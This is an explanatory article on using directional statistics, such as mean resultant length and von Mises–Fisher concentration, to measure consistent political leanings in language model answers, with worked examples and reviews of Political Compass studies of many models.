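# Measuring directional leanings in language model outputs with directional statistics

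## How a model's answers become directions

A language model can answer several hundred questions about taxes, policing, immigration and many other topics. The model has a lean if its answers tend to fall on the same side across many topics, and the questions used to measure the lean are called the topic set. Directional statistics, the branch of statistics for data that are directions, such as compass bearings or the orientation of magnetised rock, offers a way to measure a lean precisely. Its basic tool averages directions and measures how closely they agree, so it can be applied to a model's answers once each answer is turned into a direction. No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on a model's lean, so the pieces have to come from separate literatures.

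Directional statistics dates from R. A. Fisher's 1953 paper "Dispersion on a sphere". Fisher drew his examples from the magnetism of Icelandic lava flows (Mardia, 2024, *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*). The directions of magnetization were too widely scattered for the usual theory of errors, which treats measurements as points on a flat continuum.

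### Averaging arrows

The compass bearings 2° and 358° both point almost due north, but their arithmetic mean is 180°, due south. The arithmetic mean treats bearings as points on a straight line, where 2 and 358 are far apart, but on a compass they are only four degrees apart. The same problem occurs in real data. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports 24 hourly wind directions from JFK Airport whose ordinary mean was 232.5° with north labelled 360°, but 82.5° with north labelled 0°. The wind came on average from just east of north (6.3°).

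The solution is to replace each angle θ with an arrow of length 1 whose tip is at (cos θ, sin θ), then average the arrows. The bearings 2° and 358° become (0.999, 0.035) and (0.999, −0.035), and their average, (0.999, 0), points due north. The length of the average arrow, called the mean resultant length R̄, is near 1 when the arrows point in similar directions and 0 when they cancel out.

A vector is an arrow described by a list of numbers. Its dimension is how many numbers the list holds, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. A unit vector has length 1. Dividing a vector by its length gives the unit vector with the same direction. For example, (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). The unit vectors of dimension two form a circle, and those of dimension three form the surface of a ball. Mardia defines a sphere in any dimension as the set of all unit vectors.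 In dimension one there are only two, +1 and −1, and an answer of just "support" or "oppose" is one of these two directions.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

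### Three ways to code an answer

**Named axes.** The Political Compass Test asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions and returns two coordinates, an economic one (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed its scoring in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. They found that 18 propositions move only the economic coordinate, 43 move only the social one, and one moves neither. The direction from the centre of the map to a model's position therefore shows which way the model leans on each axis, and in what proportion. A single answer can point only left, right, up or down, because no proposition affects both coordinates.

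Setting the arrow's length to 1 discards the position's distance from the centre. Models at (−0.2, −0.2) and (−8, −8) get the same direction, although the one near the centre may be answering almost at random. Debevc and colleagues measured direction and strength separately, and one of their results shows an effect that an analysis of directions alone would mostly miss. When they told Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers on economic items fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-leaning answers on those items fell only from 71% to 64%.

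**Embeddings.** An embedding is a vector, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries, that a trained model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar vectors. Any free-text answer can be embedded, so no questionnaire is needed. But the vector's direction shows only which texts the answer resembles, and the embedding model's training determines what counts as resemblance. No entry stands for left or right. An answer in favour of higher taxes may well lie closer to an answer against them than to an answer in favour of gun control, because the first two are both about taxes.

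A vector's direction also reflects things unrelated to opinion, such as text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so that authors and topics stayed the same. With the embedding model BGE, a similarity score equal to the squared length of the mean vector rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the excerpts got longer. Longer answers alone could therefore make a language model seem more consistent. Scaling each vector to unit length also discards its original length, which Kulkarni warns can carry confidence or strength. There is no standard way to interpret a text embedding's length as strength of opinion, so it's hard to say how much information is lost.

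A difference vector is one vector of an opposed pair minus the other. The subtraction removes much of what the two share, mainly the subject, and keeps what separates them. The vectors can be embeddings of two opposed answers, but more often they are activations, the internal values that a language model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and an activation at any layer is a list of 4,096 numbers.

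In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fed models left-leaning and right-leaning statements on each of 17 topics. One of their methods takes the difference between the activations for the two sides and averages these differences within each of four political dimensions (economic, diplomatic, civil and society). *Persona Perspectives* (2026) builds axes in a similar way from ten pairs of opposed terms, then measures a word's position on an axis by its cosine with that axis.

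The direction here runs from the right-wing version to the left-wing version, as this model encodes them. Because the researchers supplied both statements, the difference shows how the model represents a disagreement, not the model's own stance. Measuring a lean also requires placing the model's own answers along that direction. How the direction is computed matters too. Tam took 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and computed the difference between the average Republican and the average Democratic activation at layer 18. Scored along that direction, a random Republican tweet ranks above a random Democratic one 71.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% along a direction that a classifier learned from the same tweets.

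Scaling a difference vector to unit length removes information about how sharply the model separates the two sides. A topic on which the opposed statements barely differ inside the model then gets the same weight as one with a wide gap, even though its direction may be mostly noise. A simple precaution is to keep the original length along with the direction. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) records the length of a difference of averages alongside its unit version, because the length sets how far to push the model's activations when changing its behaviour. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) splits each activation into a length and a unit direction before fitting distributions to the directions, and cautions that the two may depend on each other in real activations.

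### Which end is positive

Suppose four survey items propose background checks for gun buyers, a border wall, wider public health insurance and a cut in the top tax rate. A consistently liberal model, in the American sense, supports the background checks and the insurance and opposes the wall and the tax cut. If "support" is coded as +1 and "oppose" as −1, its answers average 0. If the conservative answer to each item is coded as +1 and the liberal answer as −1, they average −1, the most liberal score possible. A model that supports all four proposals averages +1 under the first coding and 0 under the second.

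An axis needs a sign convention before topics can be averaged together. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recodes 46 items from a large US election survey as +1 for the conservative response and −1 for the liberal one. People have to decide which response gets which sign, and they don't always agree. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) had three annotators extend a Swiss scheme of eight policy stances to voting-advice questionnaires from six other countries. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.58 for "law and order" to 0.88 for "restrictive migration policy". Of the 239 statements, 46 received no label.

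Even with correct signs, a model that gives every item the same answer can appear to have a leaning if the items are unbalanced. On the Political Compass, agreement points one way on nine economic items and the other way on nine, so a fixed answer cancels out. On the social items the split is 12 to 31. A model that answers "strongly disagree" throughout scores about 0 on the economic axis but +4.36 on the social one, well into the authoritarian half of a scale from −10 to +10. When Debevc and colleagues count how many social answers fall on a given side, they score the two groups of items separately and average the results, so a fixed answer scores at chance.

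A computed axis has no inherent sign. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the line along which data vary most but doesn't determine which end is positive. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) orients its axis so that Democratic-aligned politicians sit at the negative end, whereas Hu and colleagues make left positive by default. Anyone who pools the two has to reverse one axis. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) adds a simple check that left-leaning prompts score higher on average than right-leaning ones along the finished vector.

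A real lean can disappear from the average when opposite directions cancel. In Kulkarni's example, six orientations (10°, 190°, 12°, 192°, 8°, 188°) cancel completely when treated as arrows, although all six lie within 2° of a single line at 10°. A lean would cancel in the same way if half the topics in a set had their signs reversed.

### Circles from theory and circles by choice

Some data are inherently circular. For example, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges basic human values around a circle, with compatible values, such as stimulation and hedonism, next to each other and conflicting values, such as stimulation and conformity, on opposite sides. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives each of 19 values an angle, keeping Schwartz's order but simplifying the spacing to equal steps of about 19°.

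They then tested whether the order helps software that labels the values in a sentence. Adding a final step that rewarded neighbouring labels and penalised opposed ones made the labels more coherent when it used Schwartz's order, but not when it used a shuffled one. This supports Schwartz's circle less than it seems to, because coherence was measured by fit to that same circle. When they built the order into training instead, Schwartz's order did no better than a random one.

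*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using a language model to rate ten Schwartz values in the chat logs of 18 people. Correlations between values fell steadily with distance around the circle, from 0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites. The prompt cast the model as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, so part of the pattern may come from the model rather than the chat logs. The study also measured the values of the people chatting, so it doesn't show whether a model's own answers would follow the same circle.

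Points on a political map lie in a plane, so they have angles only once someone chooses a centre to measure from. Schwartz's values need no such choice, because their positions on the circle are the data. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that (0, 0) on the Political Compass matches average public opinion, which differs between societies anyway. The choice of centre can change a model's direction. A model at (−1, −1) lies at 225°, left and libertarian, when measured from (0, 0), but at 315°, right and libertarian, when measured from a public whose average is (−2, 0).

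### Many answers to one question

*Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) already applies directional statistics to model outputs, but uses it to judge how certain the model is. It samples ten answers to a single question, embeds them, scales each embedding to length 1 and computes R̄. Ten near-identical answers produce a high R̄ whether they are left-wing, right-wing or about the capital of France, so a high R̄ within one question is not evidence of a lean.

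A model can answer a question the same way every time and still lean in different directions on different issues. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 43 models identical prompts repeatedly, with random variation turned down as far as the settings allow, and the answers hardly changed (median agreement was above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Yet Mistral Large, one of those models, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing. Ceron and colleagues make the same distinction between reliability, which is giving the same stance when the prompt changes, and consistency across policy issues. The larger models they tested took left-wing stances on the environment and the welfare state and a right-wing one on law and order.

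Repeated sampling also makes the evidence look larger than it is. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) samples 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements, and treats a score near 0 as oscillation between agreeing and disagreeing with the statement. That makes 516,240 answers, but a lean across topics still rests on at most 239 statements. It makes sense to summarise the answers to each statement first, then combine the summaries.

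Scaling each question's average to unit length can exaggerate a model's lean. A model that gives the liberal answer 60% of the time and the conservative answer 40% of the time on every question has an average of 0.2 towards the liberal side on each one. Averaging those values across the topic set also gives 0.2, a mild tilt. Scaling each question's average to length 1 before combining them gives 1, the same score as a model that always gives the liberal answer.

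## Mean direction and mean resultant length

The average of a set of unit vectors has a length, R̄, and a direction, called the mean direction of the set.

The angles 10°, 30°, 350° and 60° fall within a 70° arc, and a fifth angle, 200°, points almost the opposite way. The arithmetic mean of all five is 130°, which isn't close to any of them. Averaging them as arrows means averaging their cosines and sines separately.

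| Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.174 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.500 |
| 350° | 0.985 | −0.174 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.866 |
| 200° | −0.940 | −0.342 |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.205 |

The average arrow is (0.479, 0.205). Its length, R̄, is √(0.479² + 0.205²), or about 0.52. Its direction is the angle whose tangent is 0.205/0.479, about 23°. Opposite directions have the same tangent, so we use the signs of the two averages to tell them apart. Both are positive here, so the angle is between 0° and 90°.

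Without the arrow at 200°, R̄ would be 0.90 and the mean direction 22°. An arrow that points almost directly opposite the others shortens the average arrow a lot but barely changes its direction.

R̄ also equals the average cosine between the arrows and their mean direction. In the example, those cosines are 0.97, 0.99, 0.84, 0.80 and −1.00, and they average 0.52. Kulkarni shows that the mean direction maximizes this average. When every answer is +1 or −1, R̄ is the absolute difference between the two shares, and the mean direction is the side with the larger share.

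When R̄ is 0 there is no mean direction, and when R̄ is close to 0 the mean direction is unstable. For example, arrows at 0° and 179° have a mean direction of 89.5°, but moving the second arrow by two degrees, to 181°, changes the mean direction to 270.5°, which is almost the opposite. R̄ is below 0.01 in both cases, which indicates the instability, so a mean direction should always be reported with its R̄.

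### Why small samples seem to agree

Five random arrows would often have an R̄ of about 0.52, so that value alone doesn't show moderate agreement. This follows from how R̄ relates to the cosines between pairs of arrows.

The squared length of a sum of vectors equals the sum of the products of every vector with every vector, itself included. For n unit vectors there are n² such products. In n of them a vector meets itself, and the product is 1. The other n(n − 1) are cosines between different vectors. Dividing the total by n² gives

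R̄² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average pairwise cosine).

The five arrows form ten pairs, and the cosines of the angles between paired arrows average 0.089. So R̄² is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.089, or 0.27, and R̄ is 0.52. The 0.2 comes from comparing each arrow with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1, and it makes up nearly three quarters of R̄².

Suppose the directions are independent and come from a population with no lean, meaning its average vector is zero. The cosine between two of them is then 0 on average, so the expected value of R̄² is 1/n in any number of dimensions. The R̄ to expect by chance is therefore roughly 1/√n, which is 0.45 for five directions, 0.32 for ten, 0.13 for the 62 propositions of the Political Compass and 0.06 for a questionnaire of 239 statements. R̄ is biased upward, and the bias is worst in small samples, so a model tested on ten topics will tend to look more consistent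 than the same model tested on 200.

The average pairwise cosine doesn't have this bias, because it leaves out the products of vectors with themselves. There is no need to compute every pair, since rearranging the formula gives

average pairwise cosine = (nR̄² − 1)/(n − 1).

*Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution* (Jabbar, Jiang and Popov, 2026) uses the average pairwise cosine as an unbiased estimate of the squared length of the population's average vector. For the five arrows it is 0.089. Its square root, 0.30, is less inflated than the R̄ of 0.52, although taking the root brings back a little bias. The average pairwise cosine can also be negative, which is no evidence of a shared direction. For example, arrows at 0°, 120° and 240° have an R̄ of 0 and an average pairwise cosine of −0.5.

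Neuroscientists have the same problem when they use R̄ to measure how consistently a neuron fires at a particular point in a brain rhythm. *Impaired recruitment of dopamine neurons during working memory in mice* compares two phases of a task only for cells with at least 50 spikes in each, and randomly discards spikes from the phase with more until the counts match. *Effect of amplitude correlations on coherence in the local field potential* compares the squared R̄ with the pairwise version in recordings from two monkeys. The two measures were very similar except near zero, where a weak lean would also lie.

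A related bias affects distances between groups of texts. *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces* (Green, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) studied the common practice of comparing two groups by the distance between their average embeddings. Random error in either average tends to push the two apart. The expected squared distance is the true squared distance plus the variance of the estimated difference, summed over all dimensions. R̄² is the squared distance between an average vector and zero, so its bias has the same source.

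Green and colleagues randomly split tweets containing the word "children" into two groups, so that the true distance was zero. The estimated distance shrank as the sample grew from 200 tweets to 10,000, but a 90–10 split always gave a larger distance than a 50–50 split, and the ratio between them stayed about the same. If every tweet is equally noisy, the formula gives a ratio of 2.8 for squared distances at any sample size. A model could therefore seem further from a party represented by 20 texts than from one represented by 200, even if it were equally close to both. Subtracting the squared standard error in each dimension makes the squared distance unbiased. It also greatly reduces the bias in ordinary distances and cosines but doesn't quite remove it.

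All these corrections assume that n counts independent observations. Suppose a topic set's 100 questions consist of ten issues with ten rewordings each, and the model's direction is the same for every rewording of an issue. R̄ is then the same as for ten arrows, so chance alone gives about 0.32, not 0.10. The average pairwise cosine no longer corrects for chance, because it includes pairs of rewordings that agree perfectly, which raise its expected value without a lean to 0.09. Using only pairs from different issues brings that value back to 0. Green and colleagues had a similar problem with 5.5 million tweets from 72,389 users. They gave each user equal weight and calculated standard errors that allow for repeated tweets by one person.

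### Concentration and dimension

R̄ describes a sample. The von Mises–Fisher distribution describes a population that the sample might come from, much as the normal distribution does for ordinary measurements. It has a single peak, and in p dimensions its density at a unit vector x is

f(x) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·x).

Here μ is the mean direction and μ·x is the cosine between x and μ. The density is highest at μ, falls off equally on all sides and is lowest at the opposite point. The concentration κ (kappa) sets how steeply it falls. When κ is 0, every direction is equally likely. The constant C(κ) makes the total probability 1. It equals κ^(p/2 − 1) / [(2π)^(p/2) I(κ)], where I is the modified Bessel function of order p/2 − 1, which statistical software can compute.

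The average vector of this population points along μ. Its length, A(κ), is the Bessel function of order p/2 divided by the one of order p/2 − 1. A(κ) rises steadily from 0 toward 1 as κ grows. The usual estimate of κ is the value that makes A(κ) equal to the observed R̄.

In three dimensions, A(κ) is simply coth κ − 1/κ. Mardia repeats Fisher's calculations for the Icelandic lava and gets a κ of 39.5 for nine specimens from a flow of 1947–48 and 7.5 for 45 much older ones. These correspond to R̄ values of 0.97 and 0.87. In higher dimensions the equation needs a numerical solution or an approximation. Banerjee and colleagues proposed a popular one in 2005:

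κ ≈ R̄(p − R̄²)/(1 − R̄²).

Many text embeddings have 768 dimensions. With p = 768 and R̄ = 0.1, κ is about 78. In three dimensions, a κ of 78 would mean the directions were almost identical.

| Dimension p | κ when R̄ = 0.1 | R̄ when κ = 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 6.5 | 0.67 |
| 768 | 78 | 0.10 |

R̄ and κ are hard to interpret without knowing the dimension p, because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosine between a random direction and μ is typically about 1/√p in size, which is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.036 in 768. An average cosine of 0.1 is therefore a slight tilt on a circle, but in 768 dimensions it is nearly three times the size of a typical random cosine. Even then, a typical direction in the population is about 84° from μ.

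Sample size also matters. If 100 directions come from a uniform distribution in 768 dimensions, R̄ will be close to 0.1, and the formula will give a κ of about 78 although the true value is 0.

Jabbar and colleagues prove that κ has no unbiased estimator in any dimension or at any sample size, so no correction can remove this bias entirely. A quantity can have an unbiased estimator only if it is a smooth function of κ², including at zero. κ fails this condition because it is the square root of κ², and the square root function has infinite slope at zero. They propose estimating κ² instead, from products of pairwise cosines.

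In their simulations on a circle with a true κ of 1, squaring the usual estimate of κ overestimated κ² by an average of 40% with 20 observations and 8% with 100. Starting from the average pairwise cosine cut the error to 13% and 3%, and their own estimator came within 1% in both cases. But in 100 dimensions with a κ of 1, every method did poorly with up to 100 observations. A weak lean measured with embeddings on a modest topic set would have a similar problem, so the average pairwise cosine summarizes it better than κ.

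κ also depends on the assumption of a single peak. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) estimates κ for 64-dimensional embeddings of places on the Earth's surface. It is around 100 within a class of land but close to zero for the whole Earth, because the embedding model's training spreads places evenly over the sphere. Since the classes contain smaller clusters, the paper uses κ only as a descriptive summary. A language model's answers could easily form clusters too, for example by subject. R̄ is still well defined in that case, but it can't reveal the clusters.

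### Uses on language models

Researchers have applied both R̄ and κ to language models, though for other purposes. In *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) used R̄ to study whether the vectors for different tokens in a text become more alike as they pass through a model's layers. They suspected that this happens faster when the most important words are at the beginning or end of the text, where attention is often stronger.

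One study used 1,000 film reviews. One language model picked out the key phrase in each review, and another rewrote the review twice, once with that phrase at the start and once with it at the end. The study then ran all three versions through Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scaled the token vectors at each layer to length 1, and computed R̄. Unlike some of the study's other measures, R̄ distinguishes opposite vectors from identical ones. If "good" and "bad" had exactly opposite vectors, those other measures would treat the two words as alike, but their R̄ would be 0.

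R̄ was notably higher in later layers than in earlier ones, so the tokens became more alike. It was also higher for the rewritten reviews than for the originals in nearly all layers. The evidence that word position caused this difference is weaker, because the rewriting changed more than the position. The rewritten reviews were less predictable to all three models than the originals, and Yusupov and colleagues acknowledge that side effects of the rewriting may have affected some of their measures.

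Chattopadhyay and colleagues judge a model's certainty from ten answers to one question. They convert the R̄ of those answers to κ and use 1/κ as the uncertainty score, so scattered answers give a low κ and a high score. They compared this score with semantic entropy, an established method that groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups.

The main test used three models with about 7 billion parameters (LLaMA-2, Mistral and Falcon) and 300 questions from each of three question-answering datasets. It measured the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. The new method scored between 0.56 and 0.75, and semantic entropy between 0.58 and 0.82. Semantic entropy scored higher in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, including all three on TriviaQA. Most of the gaps were within the margins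 of error.

The new method did better on 150 science questions with pictures, scoring 0.67 against 0.51 with the model LLaVA and 0.56 against 0.52 with Gemma 3 4B. However, the same embedding model measured the spread of the answers and graded them by matching each one to the closest option. This may have favoured the method that relies on embeddings.

The von Mises–Fisher distribution adds nothing to these results. Every question had ten answers, and the embedding dimension was fixed within each comparison, so κ always rises when R̄ rises. The test depends only on the order of the scores, so 1 − R̄ would have given the same results. Yusupov and colleagues also note that R̄ and κ lead to similar comparisons when the dimension is the same. κ becomes useful when a method needs probabilities.

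In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) try to tell human writing from machine writing using the activations of a language model that reads the text. They model each kind of text as a von Mises–Fisher distribution with its own mean direction and the same concentration κ. Under that model, the best test measures how far a text's vector lies along the difference between the two mean directions. κ only rescales this score, so it drops out once they set a threshold.

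### Why agreement isn't a lean

None of these studies measured a lean, because none compared a model's answers across topics. Even in a comparison across topics, a high R̄ shows only that the directions have something in common. With embeddings of whole answers, that could be the language they are written in or a habit of opening with the same polite phrase.

R̄ also can't show which side the answers favour. Reversing every vector in a set leaves R̄ unchanged, so a uniformly left-wing model and a uniformly right-wing one can have the same value. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) uses a signed measure of political bias that runs from −1 for left to 1 for right, with separate economic and cultural versions. This measure can distinguish the two models because someone has labelled the answers as left or right.

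Reversing the vectors does change the mean direction, but in an embedding space we can interpret that direction only by comparing it with one whose meaning is known. Liang and Li can interpret their mean directions because they know which texts people wrote. For a political lean, the known direction might come from opposed statements on many topics.

Let a be a unit vector pointing towards the left-wing end of such an axis. An answer's position on the axis is its cosine with a, and the average position of all the answers is

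average position = R̄ × (cosine between the mean direction and a).

In the five-arrow example, R̄ is 0.52 and the mean direction is 23°. If the left-wing end of the axis is at 0°, the average position along the axis is 0.48, a tilt to the left. If the left-wing end is at 180°, the average is −0.48, a tilt to the right. If it is at 113°, perpendicular to the mean direction, the average is 0. R̄, which measures how closely the arrows' directions cluster, is 0.52 in all three cases.

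Debevc and colleagues draw a similar distinction for their score, the share of Political Compass items on which a model's usual answer points towards a target side. For models with no assigned persona, they chose the libertarian left as the target because earlier studies had found a lean that way. They say the resulting score measures how consistently the models express that lean, not whether it is present.

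## Angles on two-axis political maps

The libertarian left is the lower-left quarter of the Political Compass, the two-axis map on which many studies have placed language models. Its makers introduced the map in 2001 because they thought a single left–right axis worked only for economics. Their example is France's National Front, which people usually call far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the Socialist Party's. They added a vertical axis for social attitudes, running from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top.

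### From answers to an angle

Each proposition offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each option adds a fixed number of points to one coordinate, and the total is the model's position on that axis. The makers don't publish the points, but Debevc and colleagues recovered them closely enough to predict the official scores of 50 new sets of answers with a typical error of 0.003. In their reconstruction, switching from one extreme option to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. There are 18 economic items and 43 social ones, but the economic items' heavier weights make up for their smaller number, so both axes span about 20 points (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47), the full width of a scale from −10 to +10.

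A point (x, y) lies at a distance r = √(x² + y²) from the centre. Its angle is measured anticlockwise from the right-hand end of the economic axis, so 90° is authoritarian, 180° is left and 270° is libertarian. A model at (−3, −4) is 5 points from the centre, at 233°.

Angles become unreliable near the centre of the map. If a point lies at distance r from the centre and measurement error moves it sideways by e, the arrow from the centre to the point turns by arctan(e/r). An error of 0.5 turns an arrow of length 8 by less than 4°, but it turns an arrow of length 0.5 by 45°.

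Random answers also produce an angle, and those angles are not evenly spread. Debevc and colleagues calculate that picking options at random gives a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social one. Over many tests the positions average out to the centre, but a single test typically lands about 2.3 points away from it. Because the economic coordinate varies more, roughly 64% of the angles would fall within 45° of the horizontal axis, compared with 50% if every direction were equally likely. A statistical test for uneven directions could therefore find a pattern in random answers.

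### Four directions are too few

A single answer on the Political Compass can point in only four directions, and other political maps have the same limitation. *Spatial Models in Voting Advice Applications* (Otjes and Louwerse, 2014) describes a design that began with the Dutch website Kieskompas and spread to many other countries. The design uses thirty statements, assigns each to a single dimension, and places a party by averaging its answers within each dimension.

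Applying R̄ to individual items gives odd results. Suppose a model takes the left-wing side of all 18 economic items and the libertarian side of all 43 social ones. Its answers are completely consistent, but the average of its 61 arrows is (−0.30, −0.70), so R̄ is only 0.76. R̄ can't reach 1 because the arrows pointing left are perpendicular to those pointing down. The mean direction is 247°, closer to libertarian than to left, only because the test has more social items. The official scoring puts the same model in the corner of the map, at 225°. With data like these, the percentage of economic answers that are left-wing and the percentage of social answers that are libertarian are clearer than R̄.

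Averaging the items within each topic first gives circular statistics a wider range of directions to analyze. A topic with two economic items and three social ones can point in ten directions if every answer counts equally, and in more if "strongly" counts extra. But a topic that lies entirely on one axis, such as taxation, can still point only two ways. Averaging also shrinks the sample. Groups of six would turn the 61 scored propositions into about ten topics, and ten random directions have an R̄ of about 0.32.

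### Twenty-six models on one map

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political tests to 26 models available in late 2025. The tests were the Political Compass, SapplyValues (46 items) and 8 Values (70 items). They ran each test ten times per model, starting afresh each time, and entered the answers on the official websites to get the scores.

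On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 average positions are in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception is Cohere's Command R, at (−1.42, 0.58). The scatter across a model's ten runs, which combines the standard deviations on the two axes, ranges from 0.07 points for Claude 4 Sonnet to 1.02 for Command R and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences between models account for 90% of the variance in economic scores and 96% in social scores.

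The published averages are enough to calculate angles. Twenty-four of the 26 models lie between 216° and 240°, and the other two are Command R at 158° and Grok 4 at 266°. If each model is represented by one arrow of length 1, the mean direction is 228° and R̄ is 0.96. Twenty-six random directions would have an R̄ of only about 0.2, although the models aren't independent, since eight come from OpenAI and four from Meta.

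This R̄ measures how closely the models agree with each other, not how consistently one model leans across topics. Each model contributes a single arrow, the average of all its answers. If every model gave left-libertarian answers to 55% of the items and the opposite answers to the rest, they could all have nearly the same angle and an R̄ close to 1, even though no model would be very consistent across topics.

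A model's angle is less reliable when its position is close to the centre of the map. The positions of Command R and Gemini 2.5 Pro vary equally from run to run, but Command R is 1.5 points from the centre and Gemini is 10.2. If the errors on the two axes are independent, the angle from a single run has a typical error of about 29° for Command R and 4° for Gemini. Command R is the only model in the authoritarian half, but this is weak evidence of an authoritarian leaning.

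The small scatter is also weaker evidence of stable politics than it seems, because the ten runs used the same prompt and so mostly tested variation in how the model picks its words. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, varied both the prompt and the settings that control word selection in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The settings made almost no difference to the scores, whereas the wording of the prompt had a strong effect on economic scores. Further training also changed the scores, about as often with non-political texts as with political ones.

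### Three hundred ways of asking

Debevc and colleagues varied the prompt much more widely. They tested four Gemma 3 models and four Qwen3 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions and answer format for each condition. The prompts covered 14 languages. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each of the four options instead of sampling answers. Language alone typically moved the models' coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A shift of that size could turn an arrow of length 1.5 by up to 28°, but an arrow of length 8 by less than 6°.

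Their measure of consistency, which they call directional agreement, is the share of items on which a model's usual answer falls on the target side. A model that ignores the content of the propositions scores 0.50. (This is different from the directional agreement used for steering vectors, which is an average cosine.) The results without a persona, with the libertarian left as the target, were:

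| Model | Economic items | Social items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

These figures come closer to measuring a lean across topics than the agreement between 26 models does. Even the most consistent model, Gemma 3 27B, gives the opposite answer on about three items in ten. If its two scores are treated as plain shares, the average of its 61 item arrows has a length of about 0.31, well above the 0.13 expected by chance but well below the maximum of 0.76.

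A model can be near the centre of the map without giving moderate answers. The prompts use four arrangements of the options, reversing their order, their letter or number labels, both or neither. A model that always picks the first option will choose "strongly disagree" in some arrangements and "strongly agree" in others, so its position averages out to the centre. Random guessing has the same effect. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, is near the centre and scores 0.50 on both axes, but it picks a "strongly" option on almost 80% of the items. These answers cancel out because they have little to do with the propositions.

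Assigning personas helps to separate the two explanations. Gemma 3 1B stays near the centre whichever persona it gets. Gemma 3 12B starts at −2.73 on the economic axis and moves to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist, so it must be using the content of the propositions. When told to be on the authoritarian left, the seven larger models give left-wing answers to 74% of economic items on average, but authoritarian answers to only 48% of social ones. These models don't move freely along both axes, although the compass treats the axes as independent.

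Qwen3 models scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian when they reasoned at length before choosing an option than when they chose directly, although the comparison used only 12 matched prompts per model. That shift points towards 219°, close to the direction in which the models already leaned, so it would lengthen their arrows without turning them much. Two studies could therefore agree on a model's angle but disagree considerably on the size of its lean.

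### A survey-based measure

*Only a Little to the Left* compares the Political Compass with questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades. It tests 11 older models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The team asked for free-text answers to almost all their prompts and used a trained classifier to label each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. They used three forms of every statement (the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite) and asked about each form in ten ways.

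One left-right score is calculated by taking the share of a model's answers that agree with each side's statements and subtracting the share that disagree. The score is the right-wing result minus the left-wing result, divided by two. For example, a model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% gets 0.5 for the left. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, it gets −0.3 for the right. Its score is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2, or −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores 0, so a general habit of agreeing isn't counted as a political lean.

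No model was clearly on the right, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The models with the strongest lean were about halfway between the centre and the left-wing corner. The title suggests a small lean, but the researchers call the lean of models trained to follow instructions "considerable". The title mainly reflects a measurement problem, since the Political Compass exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of a few other models. The two questionnaires also ranked the models somewhat differently, with rank correlations of 0.60 for culture and 0.71 for economics.

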